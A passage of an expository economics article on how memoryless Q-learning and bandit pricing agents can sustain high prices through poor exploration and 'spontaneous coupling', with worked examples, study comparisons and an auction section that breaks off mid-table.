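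So agents do not learn a way of colluding that works with agents from other pairs. But punishment can be specific to a pair. If two firms use particular prices to mark the stages of a price war, an agent from another pair will not know what those prices mean. The result would be the same whether the agents had learned no punishment at all or each pair had learned its own.

Calvano and colleagues had also paired agents with new partners and let them keep learning. The profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. Breaking up pairs therefore lowers prices for a while, but the agents can later learn to coordinate again.

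### What frozen agents cannot show

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude from these results that prices stay high because the agents never try the deviations that would be profitable, even though no threat deters them. Retaliation does make the one-period price cut unprofitable, and they accept that it may help to stabilise prices against such cuts. They describe this as incomplete deterrence.

For a learning agent, the one-period cut may be the deviation that matters most. An agent that explores at random usually tries one unusual price and then returns to following its Q-table, and late in training it rarely tries two in a row. If the rival's low prices make most of these single trials unprofitable, they lower the Q-value of undercutting and help keep the agent from doing it. A fully informed firm would find the better plan, but the agent has little opportunity to find it.

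The tests show that the finished strategies do not deter an opponent that calculates its best response. Because learning was switched off, the tests cannot show whether the same strategies deterred each agent's small experiments while it was learning, and so helped to produce the high prices. The tests also cover only one market and only table-based agents. Larger systems that use neural networks may learn to respond in ways that these agents did not.

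### Strategies that can be read directly

With 15 prices, the tables are too irregular to interpret by eye. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, instead had Q-learning agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and read the strategies off the finished tables. In their game, mutual defection pays each player 25, and a player who defects against a cooperator earns 50 while the cooperator gets 12. They set the reward for mutual cooperation at 32, 40 or 48 and ran 1,000 pairs of agents for each combination of settings.

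When the reward for mutual cooperation was 48 and δ was 0.9 or more, the most common strategy was win-shift, lose-shift, which earlier work had hardly noticed. An agent using this strategy cooperates only if both players defected in the previous round, so two such agents alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The rounds of mutual defection look like price wars, but they do not punish defection, because a player who defects in a cooperative round earns 50 instead of 48 and the next round is mutual defection either way. These agents use memory, but their cooperation does not depend on the threat of punishment.

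Other agents cooperated unconditionally or played tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. Win-stay, lose-shift was also common and became the most frequent strategy in the more cooperative settings when the agents explored more. It is a punishment equilibrium in those settings. With a reward of 40, for example, an agent that defects gains 10 but then loses 15 in the single round of mutual defection that follows.

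With a reward of 32, the same punishment is too mild to deter defection, since an agent gains 18 by defecting and loses only 7 in the following round. At δ = 0.95 and with the most exploration, 92 percent of agents here always defected. Grim trigger would have made cooperation an equilibrium, but agents in fixed pairs almost never learned it. Whether they cooperated under heavy exploration thus depended on whether a short punishment was enough, which supports the view that punishment matters for agents that have explored thoroughly.

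Human players sustained cooperation differently from the agents. In the settings with δ of at least 0.9 and a reward of 40 or more, grim trigger and tit-for-tat accounted for 83 to 95 percent of the strategies Kasberger and colleagues estimated for them. The people did not play win-shift, lose-shift at all. Part of this difference may arise because people met a new partner in each repeated game, while the agents kept the same partner throughout training. When the researchers trained agents in larger groups with changing partners, win-shift, lose-shift disappeared and grim trigger became the dominant cooperative strategy.

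The results from the 1,024 fixed pairs may not generalise to agents that meet many partners. Agents that always train with the same partner can settle into habits that work only with each other. Agents that meet many partners may have to learn a punishment that works on all of them, and removing memory would then remove a punishment that sustains their cooperation.

### The consequence for removing memory

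Evidence from fixed pairs suggests that punishment accounts for some of the high prices, but probably not all of them. If agents have learned a strategy like win-stay, lose-shift, removing past prices from the state makes that strategy impossible, so it can no longer keep prices high. But removing past prices doesn't help agents find a profitable deviation if they have simply missed it.

A regulator could misread the result in that second case. Once learning is off, a forced price cut will never set off a price war between agents without memory. If the regulator treats a price war as the sign of collusion, the agents will pass the test even if both are charging well above the competitive price.

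A fall in prices would also be hard to interpret, because removing memory shrinks the table, so the same amount of random exploration tries each cell 225 times as often. An agent might then learn that undercutting pays because it has tried it more, and prices would fall even if punishment had never held them up. It would be more informative if prices stayed high, because that would show that these agents can reach high prices without punishment that depends on remembered prices.

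## What pricing experiments found when memory was removed

In some experiments, memoryless pricing agents end up near the competitive price, and in others they end up far above it. The experiments differ in the game, the discount factor and how the agents explore, so the results conflict less than they seem to.

### Prices close to the competitive level

Calvano and colleagues removed memory from agents in the market from their main experiment. With one row in the table instead of 225, the agents had far less to learn, so the researchers raised the learning rate α from 0.15 to 0.25 and let exploration fade 25 times as fast, with β = 0.0001. They also lowered the discount factor δ from 0.95 to 0. The agents settled after about 5,000 periods, compared with more than 1.5 million in the main experiment.

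Without memory, the agents' average profit gain was 0.185, which corresponds to both firms charging about 1.525. Much of this gain comes from the price grid. The first available price above the competitive one is about 1.505, and two firms charging it already have a profit gain of about 0.12. Calvano and colleagues estimate that learning errors add only about five percentage points to the gain the grid alone would produce. The agents played the one-shot equilibrium in 27.3 percent of sessions. In the others, at least one agent could have earned more by charging a different price, but the average loss from these mistakes was only 1.3 percent.

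The reported settings are not quite consistent. At β = 0.0001, an agent still picks its price at random about 61 percent of the time in period 5,000, which seems too often for its choices to have settled. At β = 0.001, it would do so less than 1 percent of the time, so one of the published numbers may be a misprint.

In 2023, Calvano and colleagues tested memoryless agents again, this time with identical products that cost 1 to make. They ran 1,000 simulations with α = 0.3 and β = 0.0004. When the agents explored at random, prices almost always converged to about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, and never ended more than one step above that. With 100 available prices instead of 15, prices ended almost exactly at cost.

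In the same study, prices settled well above cost when agents without memory explored through optimistic initialization, which sets their starting Q-values very high. Both groups of agents lacked memory and faced the same market, so the difference in price came from how they explored.

### High prices without memory

In the earliest of these studies, firms choose how much to produce instead of setting prices. In this type of game, called a Cournot game, the price falls as total output rises, so firms collude by holding output down. *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model* (Waltman and Kaymak, 2008) found that Q-learning firms generally learned to collude, though usually not fully, in a setting with no punishment mechanism.

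Calvano and colleagues attribute this result to poor exploration. Waltman and Kaymak's agents used the Boltzmann rule, under which the probability of choosing an action is proportional to e^(Q/T), where Q is the action's Q-value and T is the temperature. At a high temperature the agent chooses almost at random, and as T approaches zero it almost always takes the action with the highest Q-value. Calvano and colleagues think the temperature fell too fast for the agents to learn properly. If so, slower cooling might have made the firms compete, even though removing memory did not.

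Noise can have a similar effect even when agents explore for longer. Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, simulated market makers, or dealers who quote prices for a security. In each round, two Q-learning dealers each quote a price to a client who wants to buy one share. The share turns out to be worth 0 or 4, with equal odds. The client values it at that amount plus a random term with a standard deviation of 5, and buys from the cheaper dealer if the quote is no higher than her valuation. Clients buy more often when the share is worth 4, so a dealer has to charge 2.68 to break even, which is more than the share's average value of 2. The highest equilibrium price on the grid of 139 prices is 2.8.

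The researchers ran this market 1,000 times for a million rounds each. In every run, the two dealers ended on the same price as each other, always above the break-even price, and the mean across runs was 4.97. These prices are costly mistakes, because if both dealers charge 5.00, each earns 0.30 per client on average, but if one cut its price to 4.90, it would earn 0.59.

The dealers miss this opportunity because the profit from any one client is a poor estimate of the average. A dealer that charges 4.90 earns 0, 0.90 or 4.90, with a standard deviation of 1.71. Even with an exact estimate of the average profit at 5.00, it would need about 140 trials at 4.90 for the difference of 0.29 to exceed two standard errors. Random exploration gives it about 90 trials per price over the whole run, most of them early, when the other dealer is still changing its price a lot.

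Prices were further from the competitive price when clients' valuations varied more, which makes profits noisier, and closer to it when exploration faded more slowly. A very fine price grid also made prices less competitive, because the agents spread their trials over more prices. The three researchers suggest in a summary for their business school, HEC Paris, that such dealers might need billions of trades to learn to compete more strongly (*AI Trading Algorithms Can Make Markets Less Competitive*, 2026).

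*Collusion by mistake* (Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, 2024) also attributes collusion to insufficient exploration, but only part of its evidence concerns agents without memory. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2026) lists it among the studies that document memoryless collusion, and that description fits its theory, in which two stateless Q-learning agents play a prisoner's dilemma. The agents do not learn to cooperate if they explore at a constant rate forever. But if they at some point estimate a higher value for cooperation than for defection, and exploration then fades too quickly, they keep cooperating because they have too few chances to discover that defection yields a higher payoff.

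The study's simulations, however, use quantity competition between agents with one period of memory. Cooperation became less common as the researchers raised the final exploration rate from 0.1 percent to 1 and then 10 percent. This supports their argument about exploration but does not show what happens when memory is removed. Their test of Exp3 is more relevant because that algorithm is stateless. It adjusts the probability of each action directly instead of estimating Q-values, and the apparent collusion disappeared when agents used it. Abada and colleagues suggest that the way such algorithms learn may explain this, so the missing state may not be the cause.

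### Bandit algorithms

A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses from a fixed list of actions and records the reward from each. It has no state. In *Algorithmic Collusion: Supra-competitive Prices via Independent Algorithms*, Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) gave two competing firms a bandit algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound). Each firm behaved as if it were a monopolist and treated the effect of its rival's prices as noise.

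In its basic form, UCB gives each price the score

average profit so far + √(2 ln t ÷ n),

where t is the current period and n is the number of times the firm has charged that price. The firm charges the price with the highest score. Prices that it has rarely tried get a large bonus, so it explores without choosing at random, except to break ties. The main simulations used a refined version that also takes the variability of profits into account.

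When two firms charge prices p₁ and p₂, firm 1 sells 0.48 − 0.9p₁ + 0.6p₂, and production costs nothing. The competitive price is 0.4 and the joint-monopoly price is 0.8. The firms chose among 91 prices for two million periods, and each observed its profits with random noise added. Final prices were statistically indistinguishable from 0.4 with a lot of noise and from 0.8 with little noise. A firm facing a rival at 0.8 could earn about 0.256 per period by charging 0.53, a third more than the 0.192 it earns by matching the rival's price, but the algorithms did not discover this.

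Hansen and colleagues attribute the high prices to the timing of the firms' experiments. When there is little noise, the two algorithms tend to try similar prices at the same time. Each firm then learns what it earns when both cut their prices, which is less than it would earn by cutting alone. The firms' final prices were within one cent of each other in 3 percent of simulations in the noisiest setting and 69 percent in the least noisy. When the researchers replaced UCB with an algorithm that picked a random price 1 percent of the time, prices were competitive at every noise level.

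Persistent collusion between bandit algorithms may not require two identical programs moving in lockstep. *Naive Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) finds that a small amount of asymmetry or randomness, for instance in how UCB breaks ties, may not be enough to prevent it.

Noise in profits raised prices among the dealers in Colliard and colleagues' study by hiding the gain from undercutting, but it lowered prices among the firms in Hansen and colleagues' study by making the firms' experiments less alike. So a regulator who knows only that agents have no memory and that profits are noisy cannot tell which way prices will go.

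The table lists the main settings and results for agents without memory. A dash marks an unlisted value.

| Study | Game | Discount factor | Exploration | Runs | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calvano and colleagues, 2020 | Prices, similar products | 0 | Random, fading | Settled in about 5,000 periods | Profit gain of 0.185 |
| Calvano and colleagues, 2023 | Prices, identical products | — | Random, fading | 1,000 | About 1.07, with a cost of 1 |
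| Calvano and colleagues, 2023 | Prices, identical products | — | High starting Q-values | 1,000 | Well above cost |
| Waltman and Kaymak | Quantities | — | Boltzmann, fading | — | Partial collusion |
| Colliard and colleagues | Dealers' quotes | 0 in effect | Random, fading, with high starting Q-values | 1,000 runs of 1 million rounds | Mean price of 4.97, with an equilibrium price of 2.8 |
| Abada and colleagues | Prisoner's dilemma | — | Fading | None (theory) | Cooperation if exploration fades too quickly |
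| Hansen and colleagues | Prices, linear demand | No discounting | UCB | 2 million periods each | Competitive price with noisy profits, monopoly price with clear ones |

### Why the discount factor still matters

Calvano and colleagues write that setting δ to 0 loses no generality when agents have no memory. This is correct for an agent that already knows what each price earns. As in the earlier two-price example, every price then has the same future value, so the best price is the one with the highest current profit.

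A learning agent's estimates for different prices do not all include the same future value, because the agent updates each estimate only when it tries that price. At each update, it adds δ times its current highest Q-value to the profit it has just earned. The estimate then stays the same until the agent tries that price again, even if the highest Q-value has since changed.

Take the earlier two-price game, in which each firm earns 2 if both charge the high price and 1 if both charge the low one, while a firm that undercuts alone earns 3. Suppose two agents have long charged the low price and then move to the high one, and their estimates for the high price have caught up with what they now earn. Their estimates for the low price still date from when both charged it. One agent now occasionally tries the low price while the other stays at the high one. With α = 0.15, the numbers are:

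| | δ = 0 | δ = 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q-value of the high price | 2 | 40 |
| Old Q-value of the low price | 1 | 20 |
| Value observed at each undercut | 3 | 41 |
| Undercuts needed before the low price ranks first | 5 | 19 |

Undercutting earns an extra 1 per period in both columns. But at δ = 0.95, the old estimate for the low price starts 20 below the estimate for the high price instead of 1 below, and the agent needs almost four times as many trials to correct it. If exploration has nearly stopped, the agent may never complete that many trials. The term δ max Q doesn't change which price is best, but it can prevent the agent from finding that price.

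Colliard and colleagues left this term out of their dealers' updates and note that other studies typically include it. In their view, including it wouldn't change the underlying problem, since the dealers still couldn't respond to past prices. They also expect that it would slow learning and raise the final price. Xu and Zhao find that in similar games, at high discount factors, the time memoryless agents need to reach the equilibrium grows faster than exponentially with δ.

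The profit gain of 0.185 therefore comes from a setting that makes undercutting easier to learn, and it does not show what the same agents would do at δ = 0.95. Removing memory cannot alone account for the fall from 0.849 either, because the researchers also changed δ, α and the rate at which exploration faded. When they kept the agents' memory and lowered δ to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16 percent, about as low as without memory. This result does not show that memory is unimportant, because a low δ also weakens the threat of punishment. To isolate the effect of memory, an experiment would have to remove past prices while keeping δ at 0.95 and giving the agent as many trials of each price in each state as before.

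A low discount factor does not guarantee competition either. Colliard and colleagues' dealers give no weight to the future and still charge far more than the equilibrium price. "Memoryless" describes only what an agent can base its price on, so a claim that memoryless agents compete or collude also has to state the discount factor, the learning rule, how the agents explore and how noisy their profits are. A rule that only barred pricing programs from using past prices would allow both the agents that settled at a price of 1.07 in Calvano and colleagues' 2023 experiment and those that settled well above cost in the same market.

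## How agents without memory come to share high prices

A memoryless agent can stay at a high price for a long time because it rarely tries undercutting and so is slow to learn that undercutting is profitable. But this does not explain why two agents that have switched to undercutting then return to the high price together. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, attribute the return to a correlation between the agents' Q-values, which they call spontaneous coupling.

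The agents' Q-values become correlated because each agent updates only the Q-value of the price it has just charged, and the profit from that price depends on what the other agent charged. While both charge the high price, each learns how much that price earns when the other charges it too. When both charge the low price, their Q-values for that price fall together. The agents explore independently and never see each other's prices, but their Q-values reflect much the same history. They have little data on what happens when one charges the high price and the other the low one, which they would need to judge whether undercutting is profitable.

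### How many trials an undercut needs

This example uses the earlier two-price game, now with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.9. Both agents have charged the high price, earning 2 each, for so long that its Q-value has settled at 2 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 20. They last used the low price when both were charging it and earning 1 each, so its Q-value is still 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10.

One agent now tries the low price at random while the other stays at the high one. It earns 3, and the Q-value of the low price rises to

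0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (3 + 0.9 × 20) = 11.1.

Each further trial closes a tenth of the remaining distance to 21, so the low price overtakes the high one on the 23rd trial, compared with the 7th if δ = 0. This assumes that the trials are far enough apart for the rival's Q-values to recover in between. (These figures, like the others for the two-price game below, are worked out from the update rule and do not come from a published experiment.)

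An agent that picks its price at random in 10 percent of periods tries the low price in about 5 percent of all periods, so 23 trials take about 460 periods.

### What follows the undercut

Suppose agent 1 has completed its 23 trials, and the Q-value of its low price is now 20.03. Agent 2 has been exploring too, and its low price has reached 19.95. If neither explores for the next four periods, their Q-values change as follows:

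| | Prices charged (agent 1, agent 2) | Agent 1: high | Agent 1: low | Agent 2: high | Agent 2: low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | | 20.00 | 20.03 | 20.00 | 19.95 |
| After period 1 | Low, high | 20.00 | 20.12 | 19.80 | 19.95 |
| After period 2 | Low, low | 20.00 | 20.02 | 19.80 | 19.85 |
| After period 3 | Low, low | 20.00 | 19.92 | 19.80 | 19.75 |
| After period 4 | High, high | 20.00 | 19.92 | 19.80 | 19.75 |

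Agent 1 undercuts in period 1, and agent 2 earns nothing. That lowers the Q-value of agent 2's high price to 19.80, below that of its low price, so agent 2 charges the low price too. Both now earn 1 per period, and the Q-values of their low prices fall. After two such periods, the high price has the higher Q-value again for both agents, and they return to it in the same period.

Agent 1 did not charge the high price during the price war, so its Q-value for that price stayed at 20. That value is correct only if agent 2 also charges the high price. Both agents returned to the high price together, so the Q-value did not fall. If agent 1 had returned alone, it would have earned 0 and the Q-value would have dropped. The Q-values for the low prices are still only slightly lower, so a few more profitable trials of those prices can start the cycle again.

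The agents' joint return to the high price depends on their having similar Q-values. Suppose instead that agent 2 has never explored, so its Q-value for the low price is still 10. When agent 1 starts undercutting, agent 2 keeps charging the high price for 69 periods, until its Q-value for that price has fallen from 20 to just under 10. By then agent 1's Q-value for the low price has reached 25, and both agents charge the low price for 41 periods before agent 1 returns to the high one. Agent 2 does not follow, because its Q-value is still higher for the low price. Agent 1 earns nothing at the high price, so its Q-value for that price falls too, and without further exploration both agents end up charging the low price permanently.

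In Hansen, Misra and Pai's simulations with bandit algorithms, prices rose because the two firms ran similar experiments at the same time. Coupling does not require the experiments to coincide, since agents that explore at unrelated times can still have correlated Q-values.

### The cycle in continuous time

The Q-values of two learning agents change randomly, which makes it hard to prove anything about them directly. Banchio and Mantegazza therefore use a continuous-time approximation. They imagine that the agents revise their Q-values n times as often, with each revision 1/n as large. As n grows, the random choices average out and the Q-values approach a smooth path whose rate of change at each moment is the expected revision. The proof covers any finite period in which neither agent's preferred price (the one with the highest Q-value) changes.

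They apply the method to a game in which two players each have $2 and decide whether to put it into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. Keeping the money always earns a player 2 − g more than investing it, but both are better off if both invest. When g is 4/3, multiplying the two-price game's profits by 2/3 and adding 4/3 gives the payoffs in this game, so the results carry over.

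If an agent picks a price at random with probability ε, it charges the price it does not prefer with probability ε/2. While both agents prefer the high price, the Q-values in the two-price game change at these speeds:

Q(high): α(1 − ε/2) × [2(1 − ε/2) + δQ(high) − Q(high)]

Q(low): α(ε/2) × [3(1 − ε/2) + ε/2 + δQ(high) − Q(low)]

The square brackets contain the difference between the average new observation and the current estimate. The factor in front reflects how often the agent charges that price. At ε = 0.1, an agent that prefers the high price revises its estimate for that price 19 times as often as its estimate for the low one. When both agents prefer the low price, they rarely revise their estimates for the high one.

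With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, if both agents prefer the high price, its Q-value moves toward 19 and the low price's Q-value moves toward 20. The agents cannot settle on the high price, because the low price's Q-value would overtake the high price's before they reached those levels. If both agents prefer the low price, its Q-value moves toward 11 and the high price's moves toward 10. The low price's Q-value stays higher, so the agents can settle at this competitive outcome.

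The high and low prices have equal Q-values on the boundary between these two regions. If the agents reach it with Q-values above about 18.4, they stay close to it. While they prefer the high price, trials of undercutting raise the low price's Q-value faster than the high price's Q-value changes. Once they prefer the low price, its Q-value drops quickly and the high price's hardly moves. The agents therefore move along the boundary until both Q-values are about 18.9. At this resting point, they prefer the high price 94 percent of the time and the low price 6 percent. This point is the continuous-time counterpart of the cycle in the table.

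This collusive resting point exists only if

ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g).

For the two-price game the limit is about 29 percent. With g = 1.8, where keeping the money earns only 0.2 more than investing it, the limit is two-thirds. Banchio and Mantegazza note that researchers typically use exploration rates of 10 percent or less. (One passage in their paper states the condition the wrong way round, but the formal result is as given here.)

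If ε is at or above the limit, agents that start with the same Q-values always end at the competitive outcome. Below the limit, the outcome depends on their starting Q-values. Two agents that start with Q-values of 20 for the high price and 10 for the low one reach the collusive resting point, while two that have already settled at the low price stay there.

In Banchio and Mantegazza's simulations, with ε = 0.1, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.9, agents learned to defect only when g was low. When g was high, they cooperated most of the time, with irregular lapses. The formula for the share of time spent cooperating fitted these results closely, but Xu and Zhao find that it fits less well at other settings. For example, the formula gives the same share at every discount factor, but in Xu and Zhao's simulations a low discount factor made cooperation much rarer over a range of g.

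The proof also requires both agents to start with the same Q-values. If they start with different Q-values, their paths are chaotic, so two almost identical starting points soon lead to very different Q-values. One such path still spent over 90 percent of its time near the point where each agent's two Q-values are equal, which suggests that coupling persists but does not prove it. The formula also assumes that the agents explore at the same rate. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) simulates agents that explore at different rates.

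### Learning rules that avoid coupling

Banchio and Mantegazza attribute coupling to agents learning about some actions faster than others. They define an action's relative learning rate as its share of the agent's total learning rate. For an agent with two prices and ε = 0.1, this rate is 95 percent for the preferred price and 5 percent for the other.

The problem extends beyond Q-learning. Banchio and Mantegazza consider a broad class of rules that keep one estimate per action and raise it when the action does well. They prove that for every such rule and every prisoner's dilemma, some unequal learning rates create a collusive resting point, again if the agents start out identical. Agents with equal rates eventually settle on the dominant action in any game that has one. This holds for any number of opponents, even if they use different learning rules.

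Most pricing games have no dominant action, because the best price depends on what the rival charges. Banchio and Mantegazza show that in these games, if all agents learn at equal rates and explore only a little, they end up choosing actions that survive the repeated elimination of dominated ones. When two firms sell identical products, only the lowest one or two prices above cost survive.

The two-price game shows why equal rates help. Under synchronous updating, an agent revises both Q-values every period. Against the rival's actual price, the low price would always have earned 1 more, and the future value δ max Q is the same in both updates. So if D is the Q-value of the low price minus that of the high price, each period changes it to

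0.9 × D + 0.1 × 1.

Starting from D = −10, the low price overtakes the high price after 23 periods, whatever the rival does, instead of after 23 trials at about 20 periods per trial. D then keeps rising towards 1, so the agent never returns to the high price. Always choosing at random would also equalise the rates, but the agent would then never use what it had learned.

### When exploration ends

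While the agents explore, coupling produces high prices with interruptions. But in most pricing experiments, exploration fades almost to nothing, and the agents can then get stuck at one price. Xu and Zhao's Proposition 1 covers two identical firms that choose from the same list of prices. The firm with the lower price wins the market, and the other gets a fixed low payoff. Both firms earn more when they share a higher price, but either could gain by undercutting any shared price except the lowest.

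Xu and Zhao prove that without exploration, the agents always end up charging the same price forever, and that this can be any price on the list. The agents are stuck at a price a when, for each of them,

Q(a) = profit at the shared price a ÷ (1 − δ), and Q(a) is higher than the Q-value of every other price.

The Q-values of the other prices do not have to be accurate. In the two-price game with δ = 0.9, two agents can charge the high price forever if each has a Q-value of 20 for the high price and below 20 for the low price, even though undercutting a rival that stays at the high price would be worth 30.

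Two different prices cannot last, because the agent with the higher price keeps being undercut, which lowers that price's Q-value until the agent prefers another price. Once both agents charge the same price and its Q-value has settled above the rest, they update only that Q-value, so neither changes its price again.

Banchio and Mantegazza give a pricing example with no exploration and δ = 0. Production is free, the two firms can charge 0.5 or 2, and total demand is 3 minus the lower price. Each firm earns 1 if both charge 2, and 0.625 if both charge 0.5. If only one firm charges 0.5, it earns 1.25. Both firms can still charge 2 forever if the Q-value of the low price starts low enough.

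Xu and Zhao suggest that this dependence on past Q-values explains why final prices vary so much between simulations. It also connects coupling to permanent high prices. If the 94 percent figure above is right and exploration stopped suddenly, both agents would most likely prefer the high price at that moment and would then keep charging it. It is less clear what happens if exploration fades gradually.

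With more than two prices, the agents can move back up even before their undercutting reaches the competitive price. Suppose the current shared price has a Q-value of 20 and a much lower price would earn only 0.5 per period. Each trial of the lower price gives an observation of 0.5 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.5, so repeated trials push its Q-value towards 18.5, although charging it permanently would be worth only 5. In a price war, an agent may switch to this price once the Q-values of higher prices fall below 18.5. The agent then wins the market but earns so little that the low price's Q-value drops, and the agent moves back to a higher price. Xu and Zhao explain that both agents can move up to the same high price this way and get stuck there if exploration has almost ended, but that with enough continued exploration they would eventually compete.

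The logit market in Calvano and colleagues' main experiment does not meet the proposition's conditions, because a firm that charges more than its rival still sells something. Xu and Zhao note that in such markets the two agents can also get stuck at different prices.

### Telling coupling from punishment

Banchio and Mantegazza argue that coupled agents produce outcomes indistinguishable from those of firms that sustain collusion through rewards and punishments but cannot observe each other well. In both cases, prices can stay high for long periods, with occasional price wars. A regulator with access to the agents could tell the two cases apart by experimenting on the agents.

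An agent with a punishment strategy reacts to last period's prices, even with learning switched off. A memoryless agent reacts only if the lost profit changes which price it ranks first. If it values its high price at 20 and its low price at 19.95, it switches to the low price after one undercut, but if it values the low price at 10, it stays at the high price through 69 consecutive undercuts. Its response depends on what it has learned about its own prices, so the same cut can start a price war at once or go unanswered for a long time.

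The high price is not an equilibrium between memoryless agents, because a firm could earn more by undercutting. It lasts because the agents have not discovered this better strategy. As shown earlier, undercutting is unprofitable against a rival that plays grim trigger if δ is high enough, but it is always profitable against a memoryless rival with frozen Q-values. Even a rival that is still learning can be exploited if it no longer explores and the Q-value of its low price is 10. A firm that undercuts this rival in two of every five periods reduces the rival's average profit to 1.2. The Q-value of the rival's high price then stays near 12, which is above 10, so the rival never switches to the low price. The undercutting firm averages 2.4 per period instead of 2.

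Suppose one agent's policy is frozen while the other keeps learning and exploring. If the frozen agent plays grim trigger, undercutting still starts a price war, and an agent that can see past prices can learn to avoid this by keeping its price high. If the frozen agent has no memory and always charges the high price, the other agent faces an unchanging environment and eventually learns its best response, which is to undercut permanently. Coupling therefore keeps prices high only while both agents are learning. Exploration has to be switched back on for this test, because otherwise a pair that is stuck in the way Xu and Zhao describe would keep charging the same prices.

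Stopping one agent from exploring can restore competition, even if that agent keeps learning. Xu and Zhao cite simulations by Lambin (2024) of a firm that explores only until a competitor enters its market. After entry, only the new firm explores, and both prices fall to the one-shot equilibrium. The same thing happened in the example in which agent 2 never explored.

Pricing agents with memory do not necessarily use punishment to keep prices high. Chica and colleagues show that Q-learning firms with one period of memory and no experimentation can lock in high prices either through grim trigger, a punishment strategy, or through naive collusion, which involves no punishment.

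### Whether learning is itself a punishment

One objection is that coupling is just a slower kind of punishment. In the table, agent 1 undercut, agent 2 responded with a low price one period later, and both returned to the high price. Agent 1 earned 5 over the first three periods, but would have earned 6 without undercutting. A firm that knew its rival was this close to switching would have a reason to keep its price high. It makes no difference to buyers whether the rival reacts to a stored price or to a change in its own Q-values.

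The objection is partly right for agents that are cycling. The low profits of the price war reduce the Q-value of undercutting and bring the agents back to the high price. Banchio and Mantegazza call coupling a form of collusion. But the price war corrects undercutting after it happens rather than deterring it. Agent 1 switched to the low price because that price had the higher Q-value, and the same will happen in the next cycle. An effective punishment would give undercutting a lower value from the start, so the agent would try it only when exploring.

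The loss can also lower the Q-value of the wrong price. Suppose agent 1 tries the low price once and goes straight back to the high one, and agent 2 then switches to the low price. Agent 1 then earns 0 while charging the high price, so it lowers that price's Q-value, which makes undercutting look better. An agent with past prices in its state can avoid this mistake because its update after undercutting includes the value of the next state. If a price war usually follows, that value is lower, and so is the Q-value of undercutting. A memoryless agent's update adds the same δ max Q whatever price it has just charged.

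The objection fails for agents that have stopped exploring and are stuck at a high price. They do not undercut each other, so they have no price war to learn from, and if one did undercut many times in a row, its rivals might not respond. Their prices stay high because of an outdated Q-value, which removing past prices from the agent's input does not correct. The agents became coupled by learning from their own profits, and a regulator cannot take that information away without stopping them from learning.

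## Auctions between Q-learning bidders without memory

Coupling depends on what each agent earns when its choice differs from its rival's, so changing the market's rules could strengthen or break the coupling. Auctions are a good test because the seller can change what the winner pays while the bidders keep the same learning program. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) ran this test with Q-learning bidders that kept no record of past auctions. The bidders settled on low bids under one payment rule and competitive bids under the other.

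Bidders are buyers, so a low bid in an auction corresponds to a high price in a market, and outbidding a rival corresponds to undercutting one. When both bidders bid low, the seller earns less, much as customers pay more when two firms both charge high prices.

### The same bidders under two payment rules

In each auction, two bidders compete for an item that is worth 1 to both of them. They bid at the same moment, choosing from 19 amounts between 0.05 and 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The higher bid wins, and chance decides a tie. In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, and in a second-price auction it pays the loser's bid. In both formats, it is a one-shot equilibrium for both to bid 0.95. (With first-price rules, a tie at 0.90 is also an equilibrium, because a bidder that moves up to 0.95 wins twice as often but earns half as much.)

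Each bidder keeps 19 Q-values, one per bid, and updates only the Q-value of the bid it just made. The learning rate α is 0.05, the discount factor δ is 0.99, and the Q-values start optimistically high. Banchio and Skrzypacz ran 1,000 simulations of a million auctions each.

In the second-price auctions, both bidders ended up bidding 0.95. In the first-price auctions, the average final bid was 0.24. Final bids varied widely between runs, but the two bidders in a run always ended on the same bid. On a scale like the profit gain in the pricing experiments, where a shared bid of 0.95 is 0 and a shared bid of 0.05 is 1, an average bid of 0.24 is 0.79. Calvano and colleagues' pricing agents reached 0.849 with one period of memory.

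These low bids are far from a best response. When two bidders both bid 0.25, each earns 0.375 per auction on average. If one raised its bid to 0.30, it would win every auction and earn 0.70 each time.

None of the bidders had memory, so a lack of memory cannot explain why one group competed and the other did not. Changing the payment rule alone moved the outcome from one end of the grid most of the way to the other.

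The theory of punishment would not have predicted this contrast either. Suppose the bidders could see and remember each other's bids, and punished any departure from a shared bid of 0.05 with bids of 0.95 forever. By Banchio and Skrzypacz's formulas, this would be an equilibrium at nearly the same values of δ in both formats: above 0.49 in the first-price auction and above 0.51 in the second-price auction. If the bidders took turns winning instead, the thresholds would be about 0.63 and 0.03, so collusion would be much easier to sustain in the second-price auction, where the simulated bidders competed.

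### Why first-price bidders return to low bids

Banchio and Skrzypacz considered four explanations for the gap and designed simulations to tell them apart.

One possible explanation is that a second-price auction has a dominant strategy. Bidding 0.95 never earns less than bidding lower, whatever the rival bids, and learning programs tend to find such strategies easily. To test this, the researchers made the winner pay a weighted average of the two bids, which leaves no dominant strategy unless all the weight is on the losing bid. The bidders still always competed when nearly all the weight was on the losing bid, and low bids became more common only gradually as the weight moved to the winner's own bid. The loss of the dominant strategy is therefore not the main cause of low bids.

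Profitable bids might also be harder to find in a first-price auction. If both bidders are at 0.35, a bidder would earn more by switching to any of the 12 higher bids under second-price rules, but only to the six from 0.40 to 0.65 under first-price rules. The researchers therefore limited each bidder's experiments to the bids one step above and below its current favourite, so that one of the two was profitable in either format, but the results hardly changed.

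The researchers started both bidders at 0.40, with more random exploration than before, to test whether second-price bidders could hold low bids but never discovered them during the intense early experimentation. The second-price bidders climbed back to the equilibrium, while the first-price bidders stayed low, though not necessarily at 0.40.

The explanation that Banchio and Skrzypacz settled on is that a first-price winner gains by winning narrowly. The table shows what a bidder earns against a rival that bids 0.30:

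| Bid | Profit, first-price | Profit, second-price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 (tie) | 0.35 on average | 0.35 on average |
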